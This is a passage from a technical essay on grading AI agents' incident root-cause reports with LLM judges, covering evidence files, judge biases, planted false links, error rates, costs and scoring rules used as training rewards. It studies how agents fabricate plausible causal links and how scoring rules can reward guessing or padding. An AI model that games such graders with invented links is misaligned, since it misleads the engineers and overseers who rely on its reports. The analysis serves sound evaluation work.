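In a mixed design, code first runs the factual tests on a link and rejects or flags claims that clearly fail. It then compiles a short file of numbered records for the model.

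*LLM-as-an-Improver*, a system that checks agents' work and uses the findings to improve it, has a prompt that suits the next step. In *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026), the model receives one requirement, a description of what would support or refute it, and the exact text and time of each record. It must answer "satisfied", "violated" or "unknown" and cite the records it relied on. Software changes the verdict to "unknown" if the model cites no valid record. For the shop's false link, an adapted file might contain:

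```
claim      garbage-collection pauses in the catalogue made checkout time out
supports   pauses of several seconds before the first timeout
refutes    failed checkouts that spent the delay waiting for something else

E1  metric  catalogue response time       3.8 s            14:03:30
E2  metric  longest catalogue pause       15 ms            14:02:00 to 14:05:00
E3  span    checkout/acquire-connection   5002 ms, error   14:03:36
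```

The model should reject the link and cite E2 and E3. The agent cited only the slow responses in E1, so the code must add E2 and E3. With E1 alone, the correct verdict would be "cannot be determined". The team therefore needs a list of standard measurements for each common type of event. For example, any claim about garbage collection should trigger a query for pause lengths. If the list does not cover a claim, a judge with tools can run further queries, and the grader should save them so that others can repeat them.

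*EviRCA* (2026), an agent that diagnoses failures in microservices, divides the work the same way. Code extracts the evidence, and the model never reads raw telemetry. The model gets a call-graph tool only if traces exist, and log tools only if logs exist. It must separate the cause from its effects, which is hard because one fault can disturb many components at once. EviRCA does not grade diagnoses, but a grader faces the same difficulty when it weighs rival causes.

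Some evidence suggests that such a combination works for grading. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a system in which a program controls the order of the steps while models extract claims and review evidence. On 445 recorded runs of command-line tasks, this system was more accurate than the best model-only judge in the comparison. These tasks have a final state that a program can often test directly, so the advantage may be smaller for causal claims.

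The grader also needs a rule for combining the results. *Cowork-Gym* (2026), which builds practice tasks for office agents, adds up weighted scores from code and a model, but caps the total if an essential requirement fails. A link grader could be stricter and fail any link whose cited record does not exist, whatever the model's score. Cowork-Gym also tests each grader on a correct solution and on deliberate failures before using it. A link grader could be tested the same way on the true and false accounts of the shop's outage.

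The model may still favour the explanation it is asked to check. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) cites earlier work in which text-only judges tended to confirm a hypothesis stated in their instructions and gave extra credit to apparent experts. The paper tests whether confirmation bias persists when a judge can gather its own evidence. A sensible precaution is to give the model only the claim and the records, leaving out the agent's argument as Sauron does.

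### Whether to show the judge the true path

The experimenter could also include the reference path in the file. This would expose the shop's false report, but the judge might reject a true link that the reference lacks, or give too much credit to an account that merely resembles the reference.

In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested how showing judges the correct answer affects their grading. Five models wrote plans for 3,808 tasks, each with an easy, a medium and a hard wording. A plan was an ordered list of calls to software tools. Six text-only judges graded the plans with and without seeing the correct one. The researchers measured how closely the judges' marks matched those of a program that compared each plan with the correct one.

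Giving judges the correct answer raised agreement for some, including QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, but lowered it by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The losses came mainly from the easier wordings. On the hard wordings, the published averages imply that the correct answer raised agreement by about 4.5 points for QwQ-32B and one point for GPT-5.4, and lowered it by less than one point for Gemini. Providing the answer may therefore be more useful in difficult cases, where a judge has more trouble finding it alone.

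Verma and colleagues attribute the losses to anchoring, in which the judge relies too much on the reference. To test this, they replaced the correct reference with one from a different task. On one model's hard plans, Gemini's agreement was 84.6% without a reference and 78.9% with either the correct or the wrong one. But QwQ-32B did about as well with a wrong reference as with none.

Anchoring doesn't fully explain Gemini's results. A judge that closely followed its reference should do much worse with a wrong one than with the right one, but Gemini did equally well with both. Having any reference, or the different instructions that came with it, may have changed how strictly Gemini graded. The paper's main results give 82.2% instead of 78.9% for the right reference, so the two scores may not match exactly.

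Seeing the reference can make a judge too harsh or too generous. Verma and colleagues write that strong judges penalise valid plans that differ from the reference, but their detailed examples show Gemini scoring too generously. In one, a plan lacked the last of three necessary steps. Gemini gave it full marks for order when it could see the correct plan and half marks when it could not. An incident judge might similarly read a vague link such as "database trouble affected checkout" as if it said the connection pool was full, because that detail is in the reference.

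A program can also be too strict. One plan swapped two steps that could run in either order, but the program compared steps position by position and gave the plan only a third of the marks for order. QwQ-32B correctly treated the swap as harmless. People reviewed the program's marks on 120 hard tasks and disagreed with 35 of 480. In about 16 of those cases, the plan included extra inputs that the tool allowed but the reference lacked. When the models were measured against the human verdicts instead, GPT-OSS-120B took first place from QwQ-32B. Only one person reviewed each task, but the change shows that the model that agrees most closely with a reference isn't necessarily the best judge.

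Keeping the two comparisons separate is safest. The model first judges each link against the telemetry, without access to the reference path. The grader then compares the agent's links with the reference, using a model only to match different wordings of the same event. Cowork-Gym similarly derives the expected values from source data and uses reference material only as an independent cross-check.

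| Verdict from telemetry | Link in the reference? | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Yes | Accept the link |
| Supported | No | Ask a person whether the reference is incomplete |
| Contradicted | No | Reject the link |
| Contradicted | Yes | Ask a person whether the judge or the reference is wrong |
| Cannot be determined | Yes or no | Leave the link unproven and record why |

The second comparison also reveals missing links, which a judge given only the agent's claims could easily overlook. The amount of human work this creates depends on how often the model is wrong and how complete the reference is.

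The reference can also help code choose which records to fetch. For any claim about failed checkouts in the shop, the code could add the state of the connection pool without revealing to the model that the pool is on the true path. But a file that always contained only the pool's state would reveal the answer, so the code should also include the same kinds of measurements for components that were not involved, such as the payment provider.

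## Measuring the judge's errors and the cost of each graded report

A judge that queries telemetry can make many of the same mistakes as the agent it grades. These mistakes are often visible in the judge's log of queries, results and reasoning, so the grader should keep that log for every link. The table lists eight such errors, with invented examples from the shop.

| Error | Example | Sign in the judge's log |
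|---|---|---|
| Wrong time window | The judge misreads the time zone, searches from 22:02 to 22:10 and finds no timeouts | The window does not overlap the incident |
| Wrong service name | It searches for "checkout-service", but the telemetry says "checkout" | The name is not on the list of services |
| Empty result read as disproof | The checkout log is missing, and the judge rules that no request timed out | "Contradicted" rests only on queries that returned nothing |
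| Truncated output | A search shows 20 of the 108 timeouts, and the judge calls the agent's count wrong | The number of rows equals the tool's limit |
| Wrong units | It reads a pause of 15 milliseconds as 15 seconds | Its figure differs from the record by a factor of 1,000 |
| Caller and callee confused | It blames the catalogue for time the catalogue spent waiting for the database | It looked at only one side of the request |
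| Stopping after a failed query | A search for spans returns an error, and the judge rules from two charts | A verdict follows the error without a second attempt |
| Swayed by the account | It finds the 15-millisecond pauses but accepts that they "cascaded" | The verdict repeats the agent's argument and conflicts with a retrieved record |

Code can catch several of these errors before the judge gives a verdict. It can compare every query with the incident's times and service names, attach a unit to every number, and reject a "contradicted" verdict that rests only on empty results. Tools should also warn the judge when they cut a long output. In Sauron, the grader built by Sanayei and colleagues, a search shows 20 matches by default, and the tools shorten any reply above 24,000 characters. The shortened reply includes its original length and a note that text is missing. The judge could avoid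 undercounting the shop's 108 timeouts by requesting a count instead of a list of matches.

The software around the judge can fail too. In one file task from Shi and colleagues, an agent had to rename a paper to "answer.html" but never did. The judge confirmed that the file did not exist and wrote that the agent had failed, but the recorded verdict was a pass. Shi and colleagues suspect that the judge ran out of budget or that the software picked up an earlier output. Someone who saw only the verdict would conclude that the judge had reasoned badly.

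No study in this area gives a rate for each of these errors in a judge that checks telemetry. The nearest figures are for agents that investigate failures. In tests by Lu and colleagues, DiagGuard reduced untested links but did not significantly change how often agents confused the two sides of a request. Agents abandoned a source of evidence after an error or empty result in 15.1% of runs without DiagGuard and 4.7% with it.

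A judge has an easier task than these agents because it starts from a specific claim with citations. Still, the result suggests that a checklist can make a judge fetch more evidence without helping it interpret that evidence correctly.

The part of DiagGuard that adds the fewest tokens, the word fragments by which providers measure and charge for a model's input and output, is its overview of the available data. On a separate set of 400 incidents, the overview alone raised the share of correct root causes from 43.5% to 48.0% and used 20% more tokens. The checks before and after the investigation, without the overview, reached 47.6% but nearly doubled the tokens. A judge would probably benefit from the same overview, since it lists the correct service names and units, as well as gaps in the data.

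### Missing records and persuasive explanations

Language models can rely on an incomplete record even when they have better evidence. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked judges to find answers that cited an outdated internet standard. They gave the judges the texts of both the old and the new standard. In some tests, they also included a line from a register of replacements, from which they had deleted half the entries. For a deleted entry, the line listed the old standard as still in force.

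| Judge | Outdated citations caught from the texts alone | Caught with the incomplete register |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Catches also fell when the line was limited to the true statement that the register contained no replacement. A warning that the register was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for the first three judges, but it also brought back false alarms. The task differs greatly from incident analysis, but an error log with no entries from the shop's database could mislead a judge in the same way. Using code to mark unmonitored components and block verdicts based on their missing data is therefore safer than relying on a warning in the prompt.

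A plausible explanation can also make a judge more likely to accept a wrong answer. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 judges that handle images as well as text, and they rejected wrong answers about 13 percentage points less often when an ordinary explanation was included. Deliberately persuasive explanations had no greater effect. When a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" on its own, it accepted that answer 36–39% of the time after a plausible explanation was added, compared with 10% when the added text did not support the answer. A root-cause report consists largely of plausible explanation, so a judge that reads the agent's full argument may be subject to this effect on every link.

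An agent's work can also influence where the judge looks. In a programming task from Shi and colleagues, the agent had changed the wrong part of a file. The judge read the whole file but spent most of its effort on the code around the change, and never checked the layer that contained the real bug. In the shop, if the report blames the catalogue's memory, a judge could examine that memory at length and never open a checkout span.

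Some models instead reject too many justified claims. Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, gave models short written cases and asked whether each causal claim was justified. All of them rejected at least 96% of the unjustified claims. But Claude 3.5 Haiku also rejected 60% of the 50 justified ones and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 40%, while GPT-5.2 rejected 10% and GPT-4-Turbo none. These models had no tools and most are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about a current judge. They do show that judges that reject false links at similar rates can differ widely in how many true links they reject.

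Chang also found that most models' answers changed almost not at all when a user argued for a flawed claim. But when a user only expressed doubt and asked the model to think again, GPT-5.2 abandoned a correct answer in 12.7% of cases and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 75.8%. A grader should therefore not routinely ask the judge "are you sure?" A new session that has not seen the first verdict gives a more independent second opinion.

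A judge may also overuse the third verdict, "cannot be determined". On a set of "what if" questions, GPT-5.2 chose the equivalent answer, "conditional", 92% of the time. A judge that did this with causal links would rarely make an error, but its verdicts would almost never be useful. A test therefore needs to count how often the judge gives this verdict on links that the telemetry can confirm or refute.

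### Planting false links in verified reports

A team can measure these tendencies by giving the judge reports whose errors it has planted itself. It starts with reports that people have verified link by link, such as the true account of the shop's outage. It then makes copies and changes exactly one link in each:

| Kind of false link | Planted claim | Why it could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Invented event | The database switched to a standby server at 14:03:10, which filled the pool | Database load did change at that time |
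| Reversed direction | Checkout timeouts filled the connection pool | Both events are real |
| Real but unrelated anomaly | Errors in the email service made checkout time out | The errors are real and began at 14:02:30 |
| Skipped step | The cache restart made checkout time out, with no mention of the database or pool | Both events are real and the order is right |

Every planted link needs a believable citation, because a link with no evidence is too easy to reject. The team must also confirm that the email errors are unrelated, for instance by repeating the incident without them. The claim with the skipped step is true but incomplete, so the judge passes if it reports the gap, even if it does not call the link false.

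*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) uses a similar design for written answers in fields such as medicine and law. It contains 2,092 answers with one planted error each, divided equally among four kinds. One kind removes cautious wording so that a guess becomes a firm claim. This would be a useful fifth kind of error to plant in incident reports, where an agent can mark a causal link as an inference. The test would change that label to "stated as fact" and leave the weak evidence unchanged.

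Each false link also needs a true counterpart that is as similar as possible. For the reversed link, the counterpart is the original claim with the same two citations. Without such controls, a judge that rejected everything would appear perfect. In a pilot by Shah and colleagues, one open model rejected almost every citation of an older standard, including those that were correct on the date in question. The pilot also counted an error as caught only if the judge gave the right reason. A judge that rejects the email link on the mistaken grounds that the pool was never full has made two mistakes, but a count of rejections alone would record a success.

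Sanayei and colleagues ran the closest large test of this kind. They took records of a personal-assistant agent and planted 13 kinds of fault, such as a claim about an action that never happened or a step moved out of order. Each kind had 49 pairs of one faulty and one clean record, for 637 pairs in all. Sauron caught 97% of the faults and raised a false alarm on 2% of the clean records. Autorubric, a text-only judge, caught 51% and raised false alarms on 68% when it saw only the agent's reply. With the full record of the agent's actions, it caught 84% and raised false alarms on 13%.

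An average score can hide a judge's complete failure on one kind of fault. For each kind, Sanayei and colleagues subtract the false-alarm rate from the detection rate, so a judge that guesses scores about zero. Autorubric, given the full record, scored 0.71 overall but −0.94 when the agent's claims conflicted with the final state of the system. In those cases it flagged nearly all the clean records and passed nearly all the faulty ones, presumably because it had no access to that state. A team should therefore report false acceptance separately for invented events, reversed links, unrelated anomalies and skipped steps.

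Planting more false links gives a more precise estimate of how often the judge accepts them. If a judge accepts 10 of 50 false links, the observed rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 34%. With 40 of 200, it narrows to about 15% to 26%. Links from one incident share the same telemetry, so 200 links from ten incidents give a less precise estimate than 200 links from a hundred incidents.

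The judge should grade every link several times, because its verdicts can vary from run to run. In *Veritas* (2026), a system that writes graders for agent tasks, two runs of one configuration differed by 0.083 on the study's kappa score, and two runs of another by 0.040. Repeated grading shows whether the judge makes the same mistake every time or makes errors that vary between runs, which more runs can average out. Several verdicts on one link still count as one link in the confidence interval.

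The test must use the same model, tools and prompts as the real grader, because adding tools can make one model more accurate and another less accurate. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tested judges on long computer tasks and measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on successful runs and its accuracy on failed runs. Tools raised GPT-5.5's score from 68.6% to 80.9% but lowered the smaller Qwen 3.6 27B's from 77.6% to 70.4%.

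Real agents may make errors that the testers did not think to plant. A smaller set of hand-labelled false links from real agent reports would show whether the judge's error rates on planted links also hold for errors that agents make.

### From the error on one link to the error on a report

Small error rates matter more when a report has to pass on every link. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 4% of true links and its errors are independent, meaning that an error on one link makes an error on the next neither more nor less likely. The chance that a completely true report passes is then:

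```
5 links:   0.96^5 = 0.82
8 links:   0.96^8 = 0.72
```

Almost one in five reports with five true links would fail. To pass 95% of these reports, the judge could wrongly reject only about 1% of true links. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) makes the same point about automatic checks on agents, where the chance that every check in a task is right falls geometrically with the number of checks.

The uncertainty also grows. If the 4% came from 8 rejections among 200 true links, its confidence interval runs from about 1.7% to 7.7%, so between 67% and 92% of true five-link reports would pass.

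False acceptance is different because a single wrong verdict is enough to accept a false link. If the judge accepts 20% of false links, a report's only false link has a 20% chance of being accepted, however many true links surround it.

A worked example shows what a verdict on a whole report is worth. Take 100 reports with five links each, of which 80 are true and 20 contain one false link:

```
true reports that pass     80 × 0.96^5          = 65.2
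false reports that pass    20 × 0.20 × 0.96^4   =  3.4
true reports that fail     80 − 65.2            = 14.8
false reports that fail    20 − 3.4             = 16.6
```

About 5% of the passing reports contain a false link, which many teams could accept. But 47% of the failing reports are entirely true, so a failing grade is a reason to check the rejected link and doesn't prove that the agent invented something.

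Errors on different links are unlikely to be independent. If the judge uses the wrong time zone, for example, it may fail all five links. With the same 4% error rate per link, the share of true reports that pass could range from 80%, if errors never coincide, to 96%, if they always do. You et al. describe a related risk in judges that work in stages, where a mistake in locating the evidence constrains every later judgement.

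Dependence between the judge's errors is more dangerous when the links are false. The shop's false report has two false links, and both rest on the garbage-collection pauses. If the errors were independent, the judge would accept both links only 4% of the time (0.20 × 0.20). But a judge that mistakes slow responses for pauses would probably accept both, so the real figure could be close to 20%. The planted test should include some reports with two or more related false links to measure how often the judge accepts them all.

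Repeating the judgement helps only if the errors change from run to run. If the errors were independent, a majority vote of three would cut false acceptance from 20% to about 10%. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), which checks solutions to university-level competition mathematics, repeated voting caught 41.4% of wrong solutions at a false rejection rate of 5%. A method that divided each solution into parts, proposed possible errors and tested each one caught 86.2% with about the same number of tokens. Verma and colleagues found that changing a judge's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, altered agreement with their reference by at most 0.25 percentage points.

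A team that only wants to compare agents can correct for known error rates. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates them from a small set of labelled examples, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a standard formula to adjust the raw score:

```
true share = (passed share − false acceptance) / (1 − false rejection − false acceptance)

agent A:   (0.90 − 0.20) / 0.76 = 0.92
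agent B:   (0.70 − 0.20) / 0.76 = 0.66
```

The judge passed 90% of agent A's links and 70% of agent B's, and correcting for the judge's errors widens the gap to 26 points. The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on both agents. If agent B mostly reverses links and agent A mostly invents events, the team needs to measure the judge's error rate separately for each kind of mistake. The team also can't tell from the formula which individual links are true, which matters when [each report's score becomes a training reward].

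### What it costs to check everything again

The cost of investigating the whole incident again is a useful upper estimate for grading a report. In the study by Lu and colleagues, the ThinkDepth.ai agent used 1.74 million tokens per case with Qwen3.5-plus, which cost $0.21 at February 2026 prices, and 1.47 million with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost $4.64. At those prices, 10,000 reports would cost about $2,100 with Qwen3.5-plus or $46,400 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

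Grading should cost less than investigating, because the report shows where to look. In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026), the judge used about 90,000 tokens per trial, while the agent it graded used 417,000. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model than Qwen, Sauron cost $298 for 2,586 separate requirements, or about 12 cents each. If a causal link cost the same, a five-link report would cost about 58 cents. A complete new investigation by a cheap model can thus cost less than a targeted check by an expensive one, though it may be less reliable.

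The next table estimates the cost of several options for grading 10,000 five-link reports. Except for Sauron's rate, the figures use Lu and colleagues' token counts or prices. The assumptions follow.

| Option | Cost | What the team gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet investigates every incident again | $46,400 | Nothing, compared with the other options |
| The same, with cached prompts | $10,100 | Almost nothing |
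| Qwen investigates every incident, Sonnet repeats 15% | $9,100 | False links that Qwen accepts without doubt |
| Checks on each link at Sauron's rate | $5,800 | A broad search for other causes |
| Sonnet investigates a random 1,000 | $4,640 | Any verdict on the other 9,000 |
| Sonnet reads prepared records for each link | $1,000 | Evidence that neither the agent nor the code selected |

### Where the savings come from

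**Cited records.** In the cheapest option in the table, code fetches the cited records and a few standard measurements and gives them to the model in one call per link. The estimate assumes 4,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens per link. The model cannot look up more data, so it would miss a rival cause if the evidence for it lay outside what the code fetched.

Removing checks from a judge with tools also saves money but makes it less accurate. When Sanayei and colleagues stopped Sauron from verifying its own claims against their sources, its cost fell by 40% and its F1 score fell from 0.96 to 0.93. Putting the full record of the agent's actions in the prompt tripled the cost and raised F1 by only 0.01, so letting Sauron fetch small pieces of the record was better value.

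That trade-off is worse when the judge has to show that something did not happen. On a different test, in which judges searched long records for 21 kinds of error, Sauron cost about two to three times as much as simpler judges using the same model, because it often had to examine the entire record to rule out a kind of error. Checking for rival causes also involves showing that something did not happen, and is likely to be the most expensive part of checking a causal link.

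A judge with tools resends much of the same text to the model at every step. Many providers cache the processed text and charge less when it is reused. In *Veritas*, 93–94% of the input came from the cache. Lu and colleagues priced every token at the full rate, and their totals imply that about 99% of Sonnet's tokens were input. If 93% of that input were cached and billed at a tenth of the normal price, a case would cost about $1.01 instead of $4.64.

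The grader can also save queries by storing results and reusing them across reports on the same incident. If 10,000 reports describe 500 incidents, each incident appears 20 times on average, and the state of the shop's connection pool is the same in all 20 reports. But a stored result with the wrong time zone would cause 20 wrong verdicts, so a person should check the stored results that many reports share.

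A single session can check several links that rely on the same evidence. Sauron does this, and using a separate session for each requirement cost 63% more without improving its F1 score. Grouping makes the verdicts more dependent on each other, because one misread chart can affect every link in the group.

A team can usually estimate the share of reports with a false link from a random sample of 1,000. If the judge finds a false link in 20% of them, the margin of sampling error is about 2.5 percentage points. Sampling the links within a report is a poor way to decide whether to approve it. Checking two of five links at random cuts the work by 60%, but if one of the five is false, a judge that catches 80% of the false links it examines would find it only 32% of the time.

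A cheap check can settle the clear cases and pass doubtful ones to a stronger judge or a person. *LatentSift* (2026) takes a similar approach to software repairs by filtering out weak candidates first. This reduced the number reaching the expensive grader from 16 to about four per task and cut total token use by 49.1%.

The two-judge setup misses false links that the cheap judge accepts with confidence, because those links never go to the stronger judge. *SLMJury* (2026) found that 60–65% of the errors made by its three best small judges were acceptances of wrong answers. Suppose 2,500 of the 50,000 links in these reports are false and the cheap judge confidently accepts 20% of those false links. Then 500 get through, however good the stronger judge is. By also sending the stronger judge a random sample of the accepted links, the team could estimate roughly how many are false, though it would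 not catch most of them.

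## Turning link verdicts into a score and a training reward

Once every causal link has a verdict, the grader combines the verdicts into a score. The rule for combining them determines how much a fabricated link lowers the score, and an agent trained on that score will increasingly produce the kind of account the rule scores highly.

The false account of the shop's outage describes five events: the memory stress, the cache restart, the garbage-collection pauses, the checkout timeouts and the alert. Four of them are among the six events on the true path, so its Node F1 is 2 × 4 / (5 + 6), or 0.73. Two of its four links are among the five in the reference, so its Edge F1 is 2 × 2 / (4 + 5), or 0.44. The earlier scores for this account, 0.86 and 0.40, came from comparing services rather than events.

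### Four rules applied to five accounts

The table scores this account and four others, assuming the judge makes no errors. The partial account includes links 1, 2 and 5 and marks the steps in between as unknown. The one-link account includes only the claim that memory stress restarted the cache. The last account gives a traffic surge as the cause of the database load but describes the full pool, the timeouts and the alert correctly.

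| Account | Average over links | Edge F1 | Strict gate | Root-cause gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and true | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Partial | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.88 |
| One link | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 |
| False (garbage collection) | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Wrong cause (traffic surge) | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |

The average is the share of claimed links that the judge supports. The strict gate gives 1 only if the root cause is correct and an unbroken chain of supported links, with no false ones, connects it to the symptom. The root-cause gate gives 0 if the root cause is wrong. If the root cause is correct, it gives 0.5 plus up to another 0.5 depending on Edge F1.

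**Averaging over links** needs no reference path, but it encourages agents to say very little, since the one-link account gets full marks. It also rewards padding. If the agent that blamed garbage collection added four true but trivial links, its score would rise from 2/4 to 6/8.

**Precision and recall.** Edge F1 combines precision, the share of claimed links that are true, with recall, the share of true links that the agent found. It penalises omissions, but it also rewards guessing. Suppose an account has m matching links out of c claimed, and the reference has n. Adding a link that has probability p of being right changes the expected score as follows:

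```
before:  2m / (c + n)
after:   2(m + p) / (c + n + 1)

the score rises if p > m / (c + n), which is half the current Edge F1
```

An agent with an Edge F1 of 0.44 therefore gains from adding any link that has more than a 22% chance of being right. Even for an agent with a nearly perfect score, this threshold never exceeds 50%. This is why the false account scores higher than the one-link account, although it would mislead an engineer far more.

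A grader can reduce this incentive by giving precision more weight. *ORACL* scores root causes with F-beta, a version of F1 with an adjustable balance:

```
F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)
```

With β = 0.5, the partial account scores 0.88, the one-link account 0.56 and the false account 0.48, so the false account drops to last. ORACL also subtracts a penalty once errors pass a threshold.

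Under a **strict gate**, an account that admits a gap scores zero, the same as one with a fabricated link that the judge catches. An agent that cannot find the middle of the path therefore loses nothing by guessing. The gate is also sensitive to the judge's mistakes. With the 4% false rejection rate per link used earlier, it would fail 18% of true five-link accounts.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) applies the same logic to mathematics and treats a solution as correct only if every step is correct. It also notes that this rule can fail, because language models sometimes reach a correct answer through a faulty step.

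Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests language models, scores models on finding the root causes of 59 incidents. A model that misses any true root cause gets zero for that attempt. Otherwise, its score is the share of the components it named that are true causes. The best model scored 47% in May 2026. Applied to links, this rule would give the false account zero, because it misses three of the five links.

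**The root-cause gate** encourages the agent to get the cause right first, then gives some credit for every true link. But the false account still scores 0.72, while the traffic-surge account scores 0 even though it leads an engineer to the connection pool. *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* averages the root-cause score and the path's F1 without a gate. On its scale of 0 to 100, the false account would get 72 and the traffic-surge account 33.

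### Making a false link cost more than silence

The most direct way to discourage guessing is to subtract points for fabricated links. Suppose a supported link earns one point, an omitted link earns none, and a fabricated link loses k points. Stating a link then raises an agent's expected score only if the link's chance of being right exceeds k / (1 + k), which is 75% when k = 3. With that value, the partial account would earn 3 points, the one-link account 1, and the false account 2 − 6 = −4.

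The penalty also magnifies the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly rejects 4% of true links, a true link earns 0.96 − 3 × 0.04 = 0.84 points on average. If it rejects 20%, a true link earns 0.20, and agents would learn to leave out links they had good evidence for. If the judge accepts 20% of fabricated links, a fabricated link still loses 2.2 points on average. A team should therefore measure how often the judge rejects true links before choosing k.

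When comparing agents, a team can report root-cause accuracy, the share of claimed links that are true, the share of true links found, and the share of reports with a complete verified path, without combining them into one number. Fang and colleagues found a large gap between naming one correct service and naming the exact set of causes, which shows how misleading a single figure can be. Training requires a single number, so the choice of scoring rule matters most there.

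### Undetermined links and paths missing from the reference

If the shop had kept no traces, checkout log or garbage-collection data, the judge could confirm four links of the true account but not the one from the full pool to the timeouts. In the false account, it could confirm the first and last links but would have to mark both middle ones "cannot be determined".

If the grader ignores undetermined links, both accounts get a perfect average, and agents learn to invent links where no data was recorded. If it counts undetermined links as false, the true account's score drops to 0.80 because of a gap in the monitoring.

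The grader can use the status field in the agent's report to decide how to score unsupported links. If the agent states an unsupported link as fact, the link should count against precision even if it happens to be true, because it is fabricated under the definition used here. A link that the agent marks as an inference should not affect precision. When counting the links the agent has to find, the grader should also exclude reference links that the telemetry cannot confirm.

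Under this rule, the true account gets full marks if it labels its one unconfirmable link as an inference. The false account states the pauses as fact, and only two of its four claimed links match the four confirmable ones, so its Edge F1 is 0.50. An agent can't avoid losing marks by labeling every link an inference, because it would then get no credit for links it could have proved. If a link is undetermined because the judge's query failed or the judge ran out of budget, the grader should repeat the check.

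Conversely, Edge F1 penalizes a link that the telemetry supports but the reference lacks. Suppose the shopping-cart service also lost its cached data, and its reads alone would have filled the connection pool. An agent that traces the failure through the cart instead of the catalogue reports five supported links, but only three are in the reference. Its Edge F1 is 0.60, lower than the score of the account with the wrong root cause.

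Until a person has reviewed the two extra links, the grader should mark the score as provisional. If the reviewer confirms them, they join the reference as an alternative route, and the grader scores every report on that incident again. It should measure recall against whichever accepted route fits the account best:

```
recall = highest value, over all accepted routes, of
         (supported links on the route) / (links on the route)
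```

This is fair only if each route is sufficient by itself. If the pool filled only because the catalogue and the cart both sent extra reads, a complete account must include both branches.

### What a fabricated link costs under published weights

Cai and colleagues published scoring formulas for both of their datasets, which served as the basis for competitions with 561 and 5,532 teams:

```
AIOps2025 = 100 × (0.4 location + 0.4 fault type
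                   + 0.1 evidence coverage + 0.1 brevity)

RCA100    = 100 × (0.4 component + 0.3 fault type
                   + 0.3 reasoning process)
```

In AIOps2025, location is the share of cases in which the agent names exactly the right component. Fault type depends on matching keywords or, failing that, on similar wording. Evidence coverage is the share of expected evidence that appears in the agent's recorded steps, with length limits to prevent keyword stuffing. Brevity depends on the average number of steps, L, in the cases with a correct location:

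```
brevity = min(1, exp(−(L − 5) / 5))
```

The formula is meant for a whole dataset, but applying it to the shop's outage alone shows how the weights work. Suppose the reference lists one piece of evidence for each of the five links. The false account covers two of them in four steps, so it scores 40 + 40 + 4 + 10 = 94, compared with 100 for the true account.

The account lost six points for evidence that the agent did not find. No term in the score penalizes invented links, and the account would still score 94 if the agent deleted its two. An invented link lowers the score only if it makes the account longer than five steps, and a true link would lower it by the same amount. A completely true account with nine steps would lose 5.5 points for length, almost as many as the false account lost.

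RCA100 gives the path more weight. Its reasoning score combines the share of causal-chain steps the agent matched and the share of evidence checkpoints it met. If the two shares count equally, the false account, which matches four of six events and two of five pieces of evidence, gets about 16 of the 30 reasoning points and about 86 points in total. A report that names the right component and fault type cannot score below 70, whatever path it gives. The component score also gives partial credit for naming a close neighbour of the right component in the system map.

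Cai and colleagues chose these weights because the component is where an engineer carries out the repair. A score of 94 may be fair for a team that mainly wants to know which service to restart, but it is far too high for a team that wants to prevent the next outage.

### How a score acts during training

Step-by-step rewards have worked well in mathematics. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared grading models trained on verdicts for each step with models trained only on whether a solution was correct. The models trained on steps did significantly better with 1 to 200 solutions per problem. But unlike a mathematical step, which can be checked from the text of the solution, a causal link has to be checked against telemetry outside the report.

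A common training method, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts:

```
advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation
```

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model investigates the shop's outage twelve times. Four attempts get everything wrong and score zero, four give the false account, and four give the true one. The table shows each group's advantage under three rewards.

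| Reward | All wrong | False account | True account |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIOps2025 weights | −1.41 | +0.64 | +0.77 |
| Edge F1, only if the cause is right | −1.18 | −0.09 | +1.27 |
| Strict gate | −0.71 | −0.71 | +1.41 |

With the AIOps2025 weights, training reinforces the false account almost as strongly as the true one until every attempt names the right cause. If half the attempts then give the false account and half the true one, their advantages are −1 and +1, even though their scores are only six points apart. A small weight on the path therefore mostly delays the point at which training discourages the false account. It also makes training vulnerable to noise, because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges a small grading error as much as a small real difference.

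The strict gate gives the cleanest signal when some attempts pass it, but often none do. If an agent gets each of five links right 60% of the time, independently, it gets all five right in only 7.8% of attempts. About 38% of groups of twelve attempts would then contain no success, and the model would learn nothing from them. Partial credit for correct links solves this problem, but it also gives some reward to flawed accounts.

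The evidence from incident diagnosis is limited. *A Context Engineering Framework* used 819 recorded investigations to train a small program that suggests which component an agent should examine next. The version rewarded at every turn, based on both the root cause and the path, consistently ranked first in six test scenarios. A version rewarded only for the final root cause was often no better than the original agent. The two versions differed in both whether the path counted and how often rewards were given, so the result does not show which change helped.

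### DataTrace's credit for inspected evidence

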